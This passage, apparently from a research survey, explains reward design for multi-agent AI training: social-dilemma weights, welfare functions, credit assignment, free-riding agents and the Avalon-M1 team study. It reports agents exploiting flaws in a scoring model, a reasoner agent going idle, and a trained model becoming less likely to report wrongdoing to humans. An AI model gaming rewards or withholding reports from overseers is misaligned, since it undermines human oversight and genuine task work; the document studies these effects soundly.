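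Many designers write the reward as (1 − α) times the agent's own payoff plus α times the group average, as OpenAI did with team spirit in Dota 2. With two agents, this gives λ = α/(2 − α), so the thresholds become α = 0.4 and α = 0.8. In larger groups, each member's payoff makes up less of the average, so the same λ requires a larger α. With five agents, λ = 2/3 requires an α of about 0.91.

### Other payoffs, larger groups and longer games

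The thresholds depend on the payoffs. Willis and colleagues use a version in which defecting against a cooperator earns 4 points instead of 5. Defecting then always earns a player 1 more point and reduces the other player's score by 3, so both thresholds are 1/3 and the range between them disappears.

Other payoffs reverse the order. Suppose mutual cooperation pays 3 each, mutual defection pays 2 each, and exploitation pays 4 to the exploiter and 0 to the victim. Cooperating with a cooperator then requires λ of at least 1/3, and cooperating with a defector requires at least 1. Between these values each agent prefers to match the other, so mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria. Which equilibrium the agents learn probably depends on how they behave at the start of training.

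Willis and colleagues also build two games for three players. In one, the other two players split a cooperator's 3 points equally, and in the other, one neighbour gets all 3. A weight of 1/3 on each other player is enough for cooperation in both games. But an agent that shares its reward with two others keeps only 3/5 of it, compared with 3/4 in the two-player game. In the neighbour version, each agent can keep 3/4 by sharing only with the player whose choices affect it.

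In longer games, researchers have to find the threshold by experiment. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* trained small networks in seven-player games. It started with agents that had learned to act selfishly, then raised λ, the weight on others, in steps. In Commons Harvest, agents pick apples, which grow back more slowly as a patch empties and never return once it is bare. The group's total reward averaged 295 over five training runs at λ = 1/3 and 540 at λ = 0.4, and higher weights brought no improvement. In Clean Up, apples grow only if some agent spends time cleaning a river. The total was 3,646 at λ = 1/3, 4,173 at 0.4 and 4,613 at 0.5. In a recorded run, one agent cleaned full-time, picked no apples and earned its reward from the others' harvests.

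These estimates describe how much weight it takes to move agents away from selfish habits. Agents that had previously only played alone also learned to cooperate at somewhat lower weights, though more slowly. In both games, agents trained at the estimated threshold did better than agents trained on a full team reward. The researchers suggest that keeping more of its own reward helps an agent see what its actions achieved.

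In the third game, Externality Mushrooms, giving weight to others' rewards slightly reduced the group's reward, even though the game looked like a social dilemma. Eating the mushrooms that benefit everyone made more of that kind grow, so even a selfish agent gained in the long run from eating them. The agents had failed to discover this when they trained with all the players present from the start. A designer who saw their selfish behaviour might have changed the reward, although the agents needed better training instead.

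### Sum, minimum, product or equality?

Adding payoffs is only one way to combine them. A welfare function turns everyone's payoffs into a single number, and different functions can favour different outcomes. Suppose Alice and Bob can reach one of four deals:

| Deal | Alice, Bob | Sum | Minimum | Product | Sum minus twice the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15, 1 | **16** | 1 | 15 | −12 |
| B | 11, 4 | 15 | 4 | **44** | 1 |
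| C | 8, 5 | 13 | **5** | 40 | 7 |
| D | 4, 4 | 8 | 4 | 16 | **8** |

Deal A has the higher sum because it gives Alice 4 more points than deal B and Bob only 3 fewer, though it leaves Bob with almost nothing. An agent representing Bob would learn to accept deal A if its reward were the sum.

The minimum counts only the worst-off agent, a principle that Willis and colleagues trace to the philosopher John Rawls. It favours C, where Bob gets the most. The product, often called Nash welfare, favours B. It measures a gain relative to what the agent already has, so doubling Bob's payoff counts as much as doubling Alice's.

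The inequality penalty is strong enough to favour D, even though D is worse for both agents than C. If the function subtracts the gap between payoffs only once, it always equals twice the smaller payoff, so it favours the same outcome as the minimum. If the gap has a weight below 1/7, the function favours the same outcome as the sum.

The choice can also depend on units. Suppose Bob's developer records his payoffs in units a tenth as large, so every number for Bob is ten times higher. The deals are the same, but the sum now selects C, the minimum selects B and the strong inequality penalty selects A. Only the product still selects the same deal as before, B. The product depends instead on where zero is set. If Bob starts with 10 extra points in every deal, the product selects A instead of B, while the deal with the highest sum stays the same. A designer who adds payoffs from different agents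 has to decide how many of one agent's points equal one of another's, and setting a fixed λ involves the same decision.

These functions also lead to different behaviour in the prisoner's dilemma. An agent rewarded on the sum always does better by cooperating. The minimum is 3 for mutual cooperation, 0 when only one agent defects and 1 for mutual defection, and the product is 9, 0 and 1. An agent rewarded on either of these does best by matching the other's move, so it has a reason to defect against a defector, unlike an agent trained on the sum. But this also makes mutual defection an equilibrium again.

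### Envy, guilt and changing payoffs

An agent's reward can also include penalties for inequality. In 1999, the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed a formula that starts with the agent's own payoff and subtracts an envy weight times the amount by which it is behind, and a guilt weight times the amount by which it is ahead. In the prisoner's dilemma, exploiting a cooperator gives Alice 5 minus five times her guilt weight, so she prefers to cooperate with a cooperator once that weight exceeds 0.4. She still defects against a defector, however large the weights are.

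Edward Hughes and colleagues brought this idea, called inequity aversion, into multi-agent reinforcement learning in 2018. As Willis and colleagues explain, an agent that dislikes earning less than average has a reason to punish those who profit from selfish behaviour, if the game allows it. Other researchers gave agents a bonus proportional to the group's average reward, which helped them reach the better equilibrium in games where each player wants to match the other. Later work borrowed from psychology the concept of social value orientation, which describes how someone weighs their own outcomes against other people's. Researchers often express it as an angle whose tangent is λ, so that 0° is selfish and 45° gives equal weight. On that scale the thresholds of 1/4 and 2/3 are about 14° and 34°. Experiments found some evidence that populations with a mix of orientations end up with more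 equal payoffs.

More recent methods let agents learn how to reward each other, but their success can also depend on the size of the payoffs. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan and colleagues, 2026) compared methods in a prisoner's dilemma and in the same game with every payoff multiplied by a constant. Inequity aversion failed to produce cooperation in either game. LIO, in which each agent learns what incentives to offer the others, produced high cooperation with the original payoffs, but cooperation deteriorated when the payoffs changed, even though the dilemma was the same.

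Altmann and colleagues' own method, DRIVE, bases incentives on differences between payoffs. Suppose Alice defects and gets 0 while Bob cooperates and gets −3. An agent whose payoff is at least as good as it expected sends that payoff to its neighbours, so Alice sends 0. Bob replies with his average payoff minus hers, which is −3 if he has always received −3. The method adds this number to Alice's reward and subtracts it from Bob's, which leaves her with −3 and him with 0. If she had cooperated, both would have received −1. If all payoffs become ten times larger, the transfer does too. Altmann and colleagues prove that these transfers make cooperation the better choice in the prisoner's dilemma, but they don't claim that agents will always learn to cooperate.

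### Training a language model on moral rewards

Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, trained Gemma2-2b-it, a Google model with about two billion weights, to play the repeated prisoner's dilemma using PPO. Exploiting a cooperator paid 4 in their game, so both thresholds were at λ = 1/3. They compared four rewards for each move:

| Reward | How it scores a move |
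|---|---|
| Game | Own payoff (λ = 0) |
| Utilitarian | Own payoff plus the opponent's (λ = 1) |
| Deontological | −3 for defecting after the opponent cooperated, otherwise 0 |
| Game plus deontological | Own payoff, minus 3 for defecting after the opponent cooperated |

Deontological ethics judges actions by whether they follow rules, and the rule here forbids defecting against a cooperator. The model saw only the previous round's moves. It trained against either a tit-for-tat program or a second model that was also learning. Each experiment used five random seeds. In the training prompt, the model was told to score as many points as possible, which conflicted with the utilitarian and deontological rewards.

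The model trained on game payoffs learned to defect against tit-for-tat. Once tit-for-tat began to retaliate, the model earned 1 point a round, whereas steady cooperation would have earned it 3. The reward for each move was that round's payoff, so training probably didn't count the later losses from retaliation against the defection that provoked it.

The utilitarian reward led to mutual cooperation. The deontological reward almost eliminated defection against cooperators. It also made the model cooperate more in general, although the reward did not depend on how the model treated defectors. With the combined reward, the model cooperated and defected about equally often but still avoided defecting against cooperators. Results were similar when two models learned together, with slightly more defection under the utilitarian and combined rewards.

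The researchers also trained models on game payoffs for 500 updates and then on a moral reward for another 500. The models came to play somewhat less selfishly during training, and in later tests they behaved much like models trained on the moral reward throughout.

Tennant and colleagues then tested the models against random opponents in four other games, with new labels for the moves. The deontological models almost never defected against a cooperator. The utilitarian models cooperated nearly all the time, even in a game where defecting would have produced the higher joint payoff, so they had learned to cooperate rather than to maximise the joint payoff. The two goals call for the same moves in the training game, so training rewarded both equally.

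The tests also show that the models partly learned to prefer particular words. When the researchers swapped the meanings of the two labels used in training, the models failed to adjust. *MoralReason* (2025) objects that the test games resemble the training game too closely to prove that the moral principle generalised. Results from the utilitarian models support that objection. These models always cooperated, and they satisfied the deontological rule as well as the models trained on it did.

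Like other fixed incentives, the fixed penalty works only if it exceeds the gain from defecting. In this game defecting gains a player 1 point, so a penalty of 3 is enough. If every payoff were ten times larger, defecting would gain 10 and the combined reward would favour it again. The utilitarian reward would still favour cooperation, but whoever trains the model has to know both players' payoffs to calculate it, whereas the deontological reward requires only the opponent's last move.

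### Teaching preferences by imitation

In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) tried to give OpenAI's GPT-4o a chosen set of preferences through supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers. They didn't use reinforcement learning, which scores a model's own attempts with a reward, so the results don't show what training on a selfish or moral reward would produce.

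The researchers created a "rational" agent, which maximizes only its own payoff, and a "moral" agent, which gives half its weight to its own expected payoff and half to the payoff it would get if the other player followed the same strategy. The moral agent places no direct weight on the other player's payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma used earlier in this section, a weight of 1/3 on the same-strategy payoff is enough to make an agent cooperate with a defector, and a weight of 1/2 is enough with a cooperator.

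For each agent, the team generated 400 prisoner's dilemmas with different payoffs, in which the second player sees the first player's move before replying. They calculated the best strategy under the chosen preferences and wrote out the reasoning as an answer for GPT-4o to imitate.

Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o cooperated 97% of the time as first mover and 98% of the time in reply to cooperation, and the payoffs made little difference. People in an earlier experiment had cooperated about 30% of the time in both positions. GPT-4o's cooperation stayed high whether it was prompted to be rational or moral. After fine-tuning, the rational agent never cooperated as second mover, while the moral agent cooperated 89% of the time in reply to cooperation.

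The agents did not fully match their intended preferences. The rational agent always cooperated as first mover, although defecting was the better choice given its stated beliefs about the other player. Lu and colleagues also estimated the preferences that best explained each agent's choices. The moral agent's estimated moral weight was 0.41, close to the target of 0.5, but its guilt weight was 0.44 when the target was 0. The rational agent's moral weight was 0.17, and its target was also 0.

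The team then had pairs of agents set prices for competing products over 300 rounds. One prompt stressed long-run profit, and the other stated that undercutting a rival increases sales. The table gives average prices over the last 20 rounds of three runs, on an index where 0 is the competitive Nash price and 1 is the monopoly price.

| Pair | Long-run profit prompt | Undercutting prompt |
|---|---|---|
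| Two unmodified GPT-4o agents | 0.81 | 0.12 |
| Two rational agents | 0.56 | 0.00 |
| Two moral agents | 0.37 | −0.08 |

Fine-tuning lowered prices under both prompts, but changing the prompt affected prices more than changing the agent did. The moral agents also tended to settle on a price and keep it. When a moral agent was paired with a rational one under the long-run profit prompt, the moral agent's index was 0.47 and the rational agent's was 0.40, so the pairing raised the moral agent's price.

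Lu and colleagues interpret the moral agents' low prices as consistent with their preferences, but the formula suggests that these agents should charge more than purely selfish ones. If a seller assumes its rival will charge the same price, it earns the most at the monopoly price, and the formula contains no term for buyers that would favor a lower one. Fine-tuning probably lowered prices for some other reason, such as a general change in how the model responds to strategic prompts. The experiment also can't show whether the high prices under the long-run profit prompt depended on enforcement, because it had only three runs per pair and didn't test how the agents react when a rival cuts its price.

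## Do agents that share a reward stop doing their part?

An agent trained on a team reward can end up free-riding for two reasons. If effort lowers the agent's reward by more than its contribution adds, the agent learns to do less. If effort is worthwhile but the team's score varies a lot for other reasons, training may not pick up the effect of the agent's work. More data fixes the second problem, but in the first case it makes the agent learn to free-ride more reliably.

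### Splitting a reward and copying it

Suppose four agents write a report together. If one of them checks the sources, the team's score rises by 6 points, but that agent loses 2 points for doing the work, perhaps because the designer penalizes each agent for the words it produces.

If the four agents split the score equally, the one that checks gains 6/4 = 1.5 points and loses 2 through the effort. It does better by skipping the check, although the group then loses 4 points. If every agent instead receives a copy of the full score, the agent that checks gains 6 points and loses 2, so checking is worthwhile. In general, if an agent loses c points through effort that adds b to the score of n agents, the effort is worthwhile when b/n exceeds c under a split reward, and when b exceeds c under a copied one. A small weight λ on the other agents' rewards can also make checking worthwhile under a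 split reward. The other three agents gain 4.5 points in total from the check, so any λ above 1/9 is enough.

If the reward doesn't penalize effort, an agent has no motive to shirk under either rule. Dividing the reward is harmless by itself. GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation, so cutting every reward to a quarter leaves the advantages unchanged. An agent can have a motive to shirk when it bears the whole penalty for its effort but receives only part of the benefit. The *s$^3$* method avoids this by including a penalty for the whole team's tokens in the shared reward.

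An uneven split can create a motive to shirk even when cooperating carries no penalty. *LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two agents. The team earns 10 if both cooperate, 7 if one does and 0 if neither does. With an equal split, each agent does better by cooperating, whatever the other does. But if each gets 5 when both cooperate, while a lone cooperator gets 1 and its partner 6, each agent gains by letting the other cooperate alone, and the team earns 7 instead of 10.

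Copying the reward also has a limit, because an agent's effort may add nothing. If its partner has already found the answer, or ignores whatever the agent writes, b is zero. The agent then has no reason to prefer working or shirking, and a small bias in the training method can determine which it does.

### How a shared score hides one agent's contribution

Suppose each agent on a team independently makes a good contribution, worth +1, or a bad one, worth −1, with equal probability. The team's score is the sum of these contributions. With n agents, each agent accounts for 1/n of the variance in the score, and its partners account for the rest.

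The average score is 0, so an attempt has a positive advantage if the sum is above 0 and a negative one if it is below. In a large team, a good contribution often receives a negative advantage because the partners happened to do badly:

| Agents | One agent's part of the variance | Good contributions that get a negative advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0% |
| 10 | 10% | 25% |
| 100 | 1% | 42% |

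Bad contributions get a positive advantage equally often. A good contribution still raises the expected score by 2 compared with a bad one, so the training signal is correct on average. But the number of attempts needed to detect that difference reliably grows roughly in proportion to the size of the team. Some designers accept the need for more attempts, as in *Avalon-M1*.

### Lazy agents

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, found idleness in a two-agent system whose reward did not penalize effort. In this system, called ReMA, a planner and a reasoner take turns working on a maths problem. The planner breaks the problem into steps, and the reasoner carries them out. They share one set of weights and differ only in their instructions. Every turn receives the same advantage, based on whether the final answer is right.

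After training, the reasoner often returned a blank or copied what the planner had written. In one example, the agents had to count the ways to arrange the letters of "ELLIPSE". The planner did the whole calculation itself, but overlooked the second E and got 2,520 instead of 1,260. The reasoner returned a blank, and then gave 2,520 as the final answer.

To measure how much each agent contributed, the researchers blocked the model from drawing on one message and recorded how much its predictions for the next message changed. Before training, both agents had substantial influence. During training, the reasoner's influence rose slightly and then fell almost to zero, while the planner's grew. Accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems, was 75.0% before training and 74.4% after. Instructing the planner to leave the calculation to the reasoner, and the reasoner to never give trivial answers,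 raised accuracy to 75.6% but did not restore the reasoner's original influence.

Zhang and colleagues trace the problem to the training formula, which averages the update over the number of turns. Suppose two attempts both succeed with an advantage of +1, one after two turns and the other after six. Each turn gets a weight of 1/2 in the short attempt and 1/6 in the long one, so a move that ends the conversation early is reinforced three times as strongly as an equally successful move that continues it. In the first 20 training steps, conversations with blank or copied messages were consistently shorter than the rest.

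The researchers also say that a short failure is penalised less than a long one, but their formula penalises the short failure more per turn. With an advantage of −1, each turn of the short attempt gets −1/2 and each turn of the long one gets −1/6. The averaging should therefore encourage idleness mainly on problems that the planner can solve alone, where short conversations tend to succeed. On those problems the reasoner adds little, and the shared advantage rewards its blank turns as much as the planner's calculations.

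### Rewarding influence

The researchers' remedy, Dr. MAMR, stops averaging over turns and adds two smaller terms to each turn's advantage, each with a weight of 0.1. The first is based on a message's influence. Because a single message gives a noisy estimate, the method groups messages with similar meanings across many attempts and averages their influence. (The printed formula subtracts in an order that would give influential messages less credit, presumably by mistake.) The second gives the reasoner a bonus for discarding its earlier work and starting again if ignoring that work makes a correct final answer more likely or a wrong one less likely.

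The table shows average accuracy over seven sets of maths problems. The single agent is the same model trained alone with GRPO.

| Size of model (Qwen2.5) | Single agent | ReMA | Dr. MAMR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion weights | 45.7% | 42.6% | 48.1% |
| 7 billion | 55.1% | 52.0% | 58.4% |
| 14 billion | 58.1% | 57.2% | 62.5% |

The ordering holds on average but not on every set of problems. At 14 billion weights, the single agent scored slightly higher than Dr. MAMR on MATH500 and on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems. Dr. MAMR also had a head start, since the researchers first trained it to imitate examples of restarting.

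The researchers then removed one component at a time from the 7-billion-weight version. On AMC23, a set of 40 competition problems, the full method scored 62.5%. It scored 55.0% with the averaging restored, 52.5% without the influence term and 57.5% without restarts. These results support the claim that each component raises accuracy, but they are weaker evidence about idleness because the researchers did not report how active the reasoner was in each reduced version.

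Influence also differs from usefulness, since a misleading message can change the next one as much as a helpful message does. The reward for the final answer has to correct for this. Using a separate model to score the quality of every turn is more direct, but training collapsed after about 30 steps, which the researchers attribute to the agents exploiting flaws in the scoring model.

### Two agents trained on one copied reward

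Liu and colleagues trained pairs of agents with separate weights using MAGRPO, which computes one advantage from the joint score, much as GRPO does, and gives it to both agents. The reward doesn't penalize effort, so agents should have little incentive to idle. Each team has only two members, so the signal shouldn't be diluted enough to cause much idleness either.

In the coding task, a helper writes an auxiliary function while a main agent writes the function that solves the problem. Neither agent sees the other's code. The reward checks, in order, whether both functions exist, whether the combined code has valid syntax, and how many tests it passes. It adds a bonus if the main function calls the helper's function, and adds more if the main function also does something substantial itself.

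The table gives the percentage of tests passed on HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, and on CoopHumanEval, which the researchers built from problems that divide naturally into parts. Each agent in a pair has about three billion weights, and the single model has seven billion.

| | HumanEval | CoopHumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained pair | 42.5 | 40.1 |
| Pair trained with MAGRPO | 61.6 | 71.2 |
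| Trained pair with a second attempt after feedback | 68.4 | 75.0 |
| Single model, untrained | 64.8 | 63.4 |
| Single model, trained | 65.6 | 66.7 |

Joint training clearly improved the pairs. On HumanEval, however, a trained pair still did slightly worse than the single model when each had one attempt. Some HumanEval problems, such as finding the length of a string, can't be usefully divided.

The score for cooperation rose from 22.7 to 83.4 on HumanEval, but calling the helper directly increased the reward, so the rise doesn't show how much the helper contributed. The main agent often called the helper's function and also wrote its own solution in case the helper's failed. In one problem, where the task was to return the larger of two values, the helper's code crashed on some inputs and the main agent's backup handled them.

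The bonus may still have been useful early in training. If the main agent never calls the helper, good helper code can't raise the test score, so the helper has nothing to learn from. And if the helper's code is usually bad, the main agent has no reason to call it. Both can remain in this state even though each receives the full joint reward. Rewarding the call itself gives the main agent a reason to use the helper, and the helper can then start to learn from the test score.

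MAGRPO also trained two agents to write a short and a longer summary of the same post without seeing each other's text. Their score rose from 23.2% of the maximum to 94.5%. The reward measured the ratio of the two lengths, the overlap in vocabulary and the number of kinds of transition words, so the agents learned to coordinate on those features. The experiment did not test whether readers would prefer the summaries.

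### Counterfactual credit and Shapley values

A designer can try to strengthen the signal by working out how much each agent contributed. Suppose Alice and Bob each search for the same fact, and Carol writes the answer. The team scores 12 if Carol does her job and at least one of Alice and Bob finds the fact, and 0 otherwise. In one attempt, all three do their jobs, so the team scores 12.

An agent's counterfactual credit is the team's score minus the score the team would have had without that agent. Without Alice, Bob's fact is still available and the team still scores 12, so her credit is 12 − 12 = 0. Bob's credit is also 0. Without Carol the score is 0, so her credit is 12.

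The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, averages an agent's contribution over every order in which the team could have assembled. With three agents there are six orders:

| Order of joining | Alice adds | Bob adds | Carol adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice, Bob, Carol | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| Alice, Carol, Bob | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| Bob, Alice, Carol | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| Bob, Carol, Alice | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| Carol, Alice, Bob | 12 | 0 | 0 |
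| Carol, Bob, Alice | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| **Average** | **2** | **2** | **8** |

Shapley values give Alice and Bob some credit for work that would have mattered if the other had failed. They also always add up to the team's score, while counterfactual credits may not. If Bob were absent, removing either Alice or Carol would lose all 12 points, so each would get a counterfactual credit of 12, for a total of 24. Their Shapley values would be 6 each.

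Counterfactual and Shapley credit also create different incentives when agents would rather avoid effort. Counterfactual credit subtracts the score without Carol, which doesn't depend on what she does, so her best choice is the same as under a copied reward. If writing takes effort worth 10 points to her, she still gains by writing, because she receives 12. Under Shapley credit she receives only 8 and does better by stopping, although the team then loses 12 points to save her 10 points of effort. Shapley values split the score between agents, so they can recreate the incentive problem of a split reward.

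Alice and Bob show the opposite case. If searching subtracts 1 point from the searcher's reward, Shapley credit gives each of them 2 points and both keep searching, though one search would be enough. Counterfactual credit gives each of them 0, so each does better by stopping. Once one has stopped, the other's credit rises to 12 and searching becomes worthwhile again. Having one searcher is therefore both efficient and an equilibrium under counterfactual credit, but if both agents update at the same time, both could stop.

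Counterfactual credit removes noise when it compares two outcomes that have the same random draws. In the earlier example with contributions of +1 and −1, subtracting what the other nine agents produced in that attempt leaves exactly the agent's own contribution. This calculation requires one extra outcome per agent. Exact Shapley values require the outcome for every possible subteam, of which there are 7 for three agents and 1,023 for ten. With language models, each outcome may require new text, because Carol would write a different answer without Alice's fact.

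### CCPO: comparing a pair with one agent alone

*Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) applied counterfactual credit to pairs of language models. One agent, the Thinker, writes out its reasoning, and the other, the Solver, reads it and answers a maths problem. The method, CCPO, also has the Solver answer without the Thinker's text. The Thinker's credit is the pair's score minus the Solver's score when it answers alone. The Thinker gets 1 if only the pair's answer is right, 0 if both answers are right, and −1 if only the Solver's solo answer is right.

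Removing the Solver would leave no answer to compare, so its reward is instead a mix of the pair's score and the score the Solver gets working alone. The pair's score gets more weight if the Thinker has tended to help in the past.

Each cell in the table gives accuracy with a shared reward, then with CCPO. Both use GRPO.

| Model | MATH500 | AMC23 | Gaokao2023 | MinervaMath |
|---|---|---|---|---|
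| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60.0 → 61.0 | 20.0 → 35.0 | 43.9 → 41.6 | 13.6 → 14.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.8 → 53.4 | 25.0 → 35.0 | 38.7 → 39.5 | 16.5 → 20.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 75.4 → 77.6 | 57.5 → 45.0 | 57.7 → 59.7 | 24.6 → 26.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 78.0 → 79.4 | 42.5 → 52.5 | 58.7 → 57.4 | 26.8 → 27.9 |

CCPO was ahead in 13 of these 16 comparisons, including all four on MATH500, whose problems resemble the training data. But those four gains are between 1 and 2.2 points, and each comes from a single training run. With 500 problems, chance alone gives each accuracy figure a standard error of about 2 points. Qwen2.5-7B's 12.5-point loss on AMC23 is a difference of five problems. CCPO also scored lower on AIME25, a harder competition set, with both models that have a reported comparison.

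The gains also disappeared in some experiments with GSPO, a related training method. For Olmo3-7B, accuracy on MATH500 was 87.0% with the shared reward and 84.4% with CCPO. An alternative called SEPO, which adjusts the shared reward slightly according to how the agents rate themselves and each other, also reached 87.0%.

Li and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, subtracting the lone Solver's score leaves the Thinker's expected update unchanged. This kind of counterfactual credit therefore can't fix a bad incentive, and the shared reward didn't create one because effort carried no penalty. The subtraction can help only by making the updates less noisy. The proof shows when it does so compared with subtracting nothing, but not compared with GRPO, which already subtracts the average score on the same question.

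This version of counterfactual credit may even add noise compared with GRPO's own baseline, because the lone Solver's answer is sampled independently of the pair's. Suppose the pair solves a question 60% of the time and the lone Solver 50%. The pair's score has a variance of 0.24, while the difference between the two scores has a variance of 0.24 + 0.25 = 0.49. Averaging many solo answers would remove the extra noise, but it would also make the subtracted term a constant for each question, which GRPO's baseline already cancels. The improvements may therefore come more from the Solver's changed reward, or from chance, than from better credit for the Thinker.

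Removing the Thinker from three trained pairs lowered accuracy on MATH500 by 1.4 to 4.6 points, so the Solver was making some use of the Thinker's text. Without the same test on pairs trained with the shared reward, it is unclear whether CCPO made the Thinker less idle.

### Paying agents to contribute

If effort does have a cost, the designer can change the payoffs. Liang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Contributes!*, start from a public-goods game. Their system, MAC-SPGG, has three models work on a task one after another, each reading some or all of the earlier output. The last model's output is the team's answer. Each agent's reward is

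−own cost + (ρ/n) × team score − penalty if the team misses a target + γ × (own score ÷ target) × team score

The first two terms are the split reward with a private cost, where ρ sets how much the team's success is worth. Every agent receives the penalty if the team's score is below the target. The last term is a bonus for an agent's own quality, and this bonus grows with the team's success.

Suppose there are three agents and ρ is 1.5. An agent can raise both its own score and the team's by 1 point, but doing so subtracts 0.6 from its payoff. Its share of the benefit is 1.5/3 = 0.5, so without the bonus it does better by not contributing. If the team is at its target and γ is 0.2, the extra point raises the bonus by at least 0.2. The agent then gains at least 0.7, which is more than the 0.6 it loses, so contributing becomes the better choice.

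Liang and colleagues prove that under certain conditions the game has a unique subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which every agent contributes and the team reaches its target. In a subgame-perfect equilibrium, each agent's strategy is a best reply to the others' strategies from every point in the sequence, so the equilibrium doesn't depend on threats that an agent would not carry out.

However, the theorem's conditions exclude much of the original problem. One requires ρ/n to exceed the cost of an extra point of quality, even at the highest quality level. For an agent whose extra point raises the team's score by a full point, this is the earlier condition b/n > c, so the agent would contribute without any bonus. The theorem does not cover the example above, where there is a real dilemma, because ρ would have to be above 1.8. The bonus matters more for early agents whose work only partly reaches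 the final answer.

The proof also assumes that every agent's score is above some positive minimum, on the grounds that language models do not return empty answers, but ReMA's reasoner did return them. This assumption rules out complete idleness, so the proof partly assumes its conclusion that every agent contributes something. The bonus also requires a reliable score for each agent's separate output, and an agent can score well without helping the team, for example by repeating what a previous agent has already worked out.

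In the experiments, each agent had a small controller, trained by reinforcement learning, that chose the settings its language model used to generate text. With three copies of Qwen3-8B, each reading only the previous agent's output, accuracy on GSM8K was 77% without the mechanism and 94% with it. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, accuracy rose from 71% to 78%.

These are large gains in accuracy, but the researchers did not measure whether agents had been withholding effort before or stopped afterwards. The order of the models mattered as much as the mechanism. In a mixed team that used the mechanism throughout, accuracy on GSM8K was 95% with the strongest model last and as low as 66% with the weakest last.

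### Poor teamwork before any training

Agents can also fail to help each other when no reward has shaped their teamwork. In the public-goods games described earlier, some models contributed little although nobody had trained them on the game. Liu and colleagues' untrained coding pairs had instructions explaining each agent's role but still passed far fewer tests than a single larger model. The main agent tended to guess wrongly what the helper's function did. Letting the agents read each other's first drafts and revise did not help, as the pass rate on HumanEval was 41.2% with revision and 42.5% without it. Each agent changed its code to fit the other's old draft, so the new versions could also fail to match.

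Liang and colleagues' chains show a similar loss, even though their models are equally strong. A chain of three copies of Qwen3-8B without the reward mechanism scored 77% on GSM8K, while a single copy told to reason step by step scored 89%. Neither a penalty for effort nor a diluted training signal can explain that drop.

A designer who finds an idle or unhelpful agent after training therefore needs to know how it behaved before training. In Zhang and colleagues' work, the reasoner contributed substantially at the start and lost its influence as training went on, which is good evidence that training caused its idleness. If an agent was already unhelpful at the start, splitting the reward differently may help less than clearer instructions or practice working with a partner.

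## What does a single shared reward teach an organisation of agents?

Most of the teams described so far had two or three members and worked on short problems. In *Avalon-M1*, researchers at General Reasoning trained teams of up to nine agents on tasks lasting up to five hours and gave every agent the same credit for the team's result. The teams became better organised and their members offered each other more help, but on average the teams scored about the same as eight agents working separately. As training went on, the model also became much less likely to report some kinds of wrongdoing to a human.

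### A lead agent and its specialists

The researchers trained an NVIDIA base model with 120 billion weights, about 12 billion of which are active for each token, to imitate 38,374 examples from another model, GLM-5.2. Then they ran 200 steps of reinforcement learning on 147 kinds of task, including software projects, mathematical proofs, financial research and simulated betting.

Each attempt begins with a single agent, called the CEO. It reads the task, plans a team and hires specialists by writing a role description for each, such as "Data Engineer". The agents share files and a message board, and any agent can read a teammate's full record of reasoning and actions. The CEO can also do some of the work itself and can hire or fire specialists at any time.

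All the agents run on the same weights. A data engineer differs from a tester only in the text in its context, which includes its role description and everything it has received since it was hired. An update that makes one specialist more likely to check its work therefore makes all the other agents more likely to check theirs.

### How the team earns its reward

An agent's action can earn a reward during the task, for example by making a piece of software pass more tests. The team's reward is the sum of its agents' rewards, minus a few penalties for things like malformed tool calls. The method compares attempts in groups of 16, as GRPO does, and gives the same advantage to every token the agents write in an attempt.

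Suppose three specialists earn 6, 3 and 0 points, and the average total for the group is 7. The team's total is 9, so every agent gets an advantage of +2, including the one that earned nothing. In the terms used earlier, λ is 1 and μ is 0.

*Stronger Together* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) points out that GRPO's usual grouping fails inside a team because prompts differ by role and turn. Comparing whole teams on the same task also avoids this problem.

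A shared score is a noisy measure of any one agent's work, and in this study attempts could also run to millions of tokens, all with the same advantage. The researchers relied on large amounts of data to overcome this noise. Each update drew on about 200 groups of attempts early in training and up to 900 later. They had some reason to expect this to work, because small networks trained to play StarCraft on the team reward alone had already matched methods designed to divide credit. They are less sure that the approach would work for teams of hundreds.

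A shared reward does not by itself favour teamwork. If one agent can do the whole task slowly and earn the same total, the CEO has no reason to delegate. The researchers therefore set a time limit, which rose from two hours at the start of training to just over five at the end. They preferred tasks in which unfinished work earns some reward, so that teams score higher if they get more done before the deadline. In a typical step, between 35% and 50% of attempts ran until the limit. Teams got no bonus for finishing early.

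The researchers also penalised the CEO for hiring too few agents. For each task, they set a random maximum number of hires, from zero to eight. The team lost points for each place left empty, and the penalty per place depended on the task. If the penalty is 0.5 points per place and the CEO hires five specialists out of a possible eight, the team loses 1.5 points. The CEO would do better to hire three more, even if they lowered the task score by 1 point.

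The penalty therefore influenced team size, so large teams during training are not evidence that they were useful. The penalty may also have increased messaging by giving agents more teammates to write to. But it did not reward messages directly, so training could reinforce them only when they occurred in attempts that scored well for other reasons.

### Rewards at Kimi and DeepSeek

According to *Avalon-M1*, Moonshot trained only the orchestrator of Kimi K2.5, the agent that divides up the task, and froze the subagents because credit was ambiguous and training was unstable. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) also reports that Moonshot trained the orchestrator by reinforcement learning, with up to 100 subagents and 1,500 coordinated steps. It adds that Moonshot used a measure called critical steps, which penalises the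 orchestrator for creating parallel work that brings no real progress.

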